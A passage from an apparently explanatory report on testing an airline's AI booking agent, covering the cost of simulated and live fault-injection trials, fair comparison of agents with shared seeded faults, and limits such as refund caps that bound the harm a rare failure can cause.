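A small team would spend more on people's time than on the runs. At 50 cents each, the 1,280 simulated runs, including the clean ones, would cost $640. Reviewing 1,500 live tasks at two minutes each would take 50 hours, and writing the hidden faults and building the simulator would take more time still.

An AI judge can do some of the reviewing, but its mistakes mean that the test needs more sessions. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, using an AI judge cut the number of reliable labels needed from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions from 3,045 to 8,943. That trade is worthwhile only if extra sessions are easy to run, which they aren't with live customers.

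The team could run the scripted tests on every change and save the hidden ones for major releases. AWS suggests injecting faults at least monthly and expanding the list every quarter. It gives no data to support those intervals, and it sells the testing services it recommends, but testing regularly is reasonable. A team with very limited resources should start with faults that are both common and harmful, such as the payment timeout.

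Another objection is that random, hidden and natural faults make it hard to compare agents, since each one may face different problems. Placing the fault in the system that the agents share partly addresses this. In *ANI-Gamut*, Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that configures computer networks through several kinds of interface. They disturbed the network, for example by dropping packets or freezing a device, and replayed the same seeded faults for every interface. For the booking agent, a tester could lock the reservation for 30 seconds instead of making the third tool call fail.

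The test still isn't perfectly fair, because the same fault can be easier to handle through one interface than another. In four faulted runs per interface, the agent succeeded every time with the most structured interface and never with a raw command line, but the structured interface didn't need to read the disturbed network. The airline can give every candidate agent the same set of hidden faults before revealing any of them. In the live trial, it can randomly assign customers to two agents during the same hours. It should use the scripted tests, which stay the same, for comparisons with last year's agent.

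The most serious objection is that injected faults could harm customers. AWS advises running fault experiments in tightly restricted environments outside production and holding quarterly exercises in production-like ones. The booking agent's plan follows this advice by injecting faults only into copies of the airline's systems. Chawla and Koul give similar advice for replays that run a destructive tool.

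The live trial can still do damage through natural failures, so its safety depends on limits outside the agent. Bracciale and colleagues found no harm to other customers' services in any of the 88 runs they report, with or without faults. They credit this partly to the agents giving up instead of breaking things, and partly to the network keeping customers separate. The result is encouraging, but 88 runs without damage only put an upper bound of about 3% on the rate of damage, and the network operators' target is nearer one in 100,000.

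No affordable trial could demonstrate a rate that low. Li and colleagues add that sampling can't put an upper limit on the expected harm if a very rare failure could be arbitrarily costly. The airline can cap that cost. If the payment system rejects any refund above $200 without an employee's approval, no unforeseen fault can make the agent pay out more than that at once. A total limit of $2,000 a day also caps the loss if the agent repeats the same mistake on many bookings before anyone notices.
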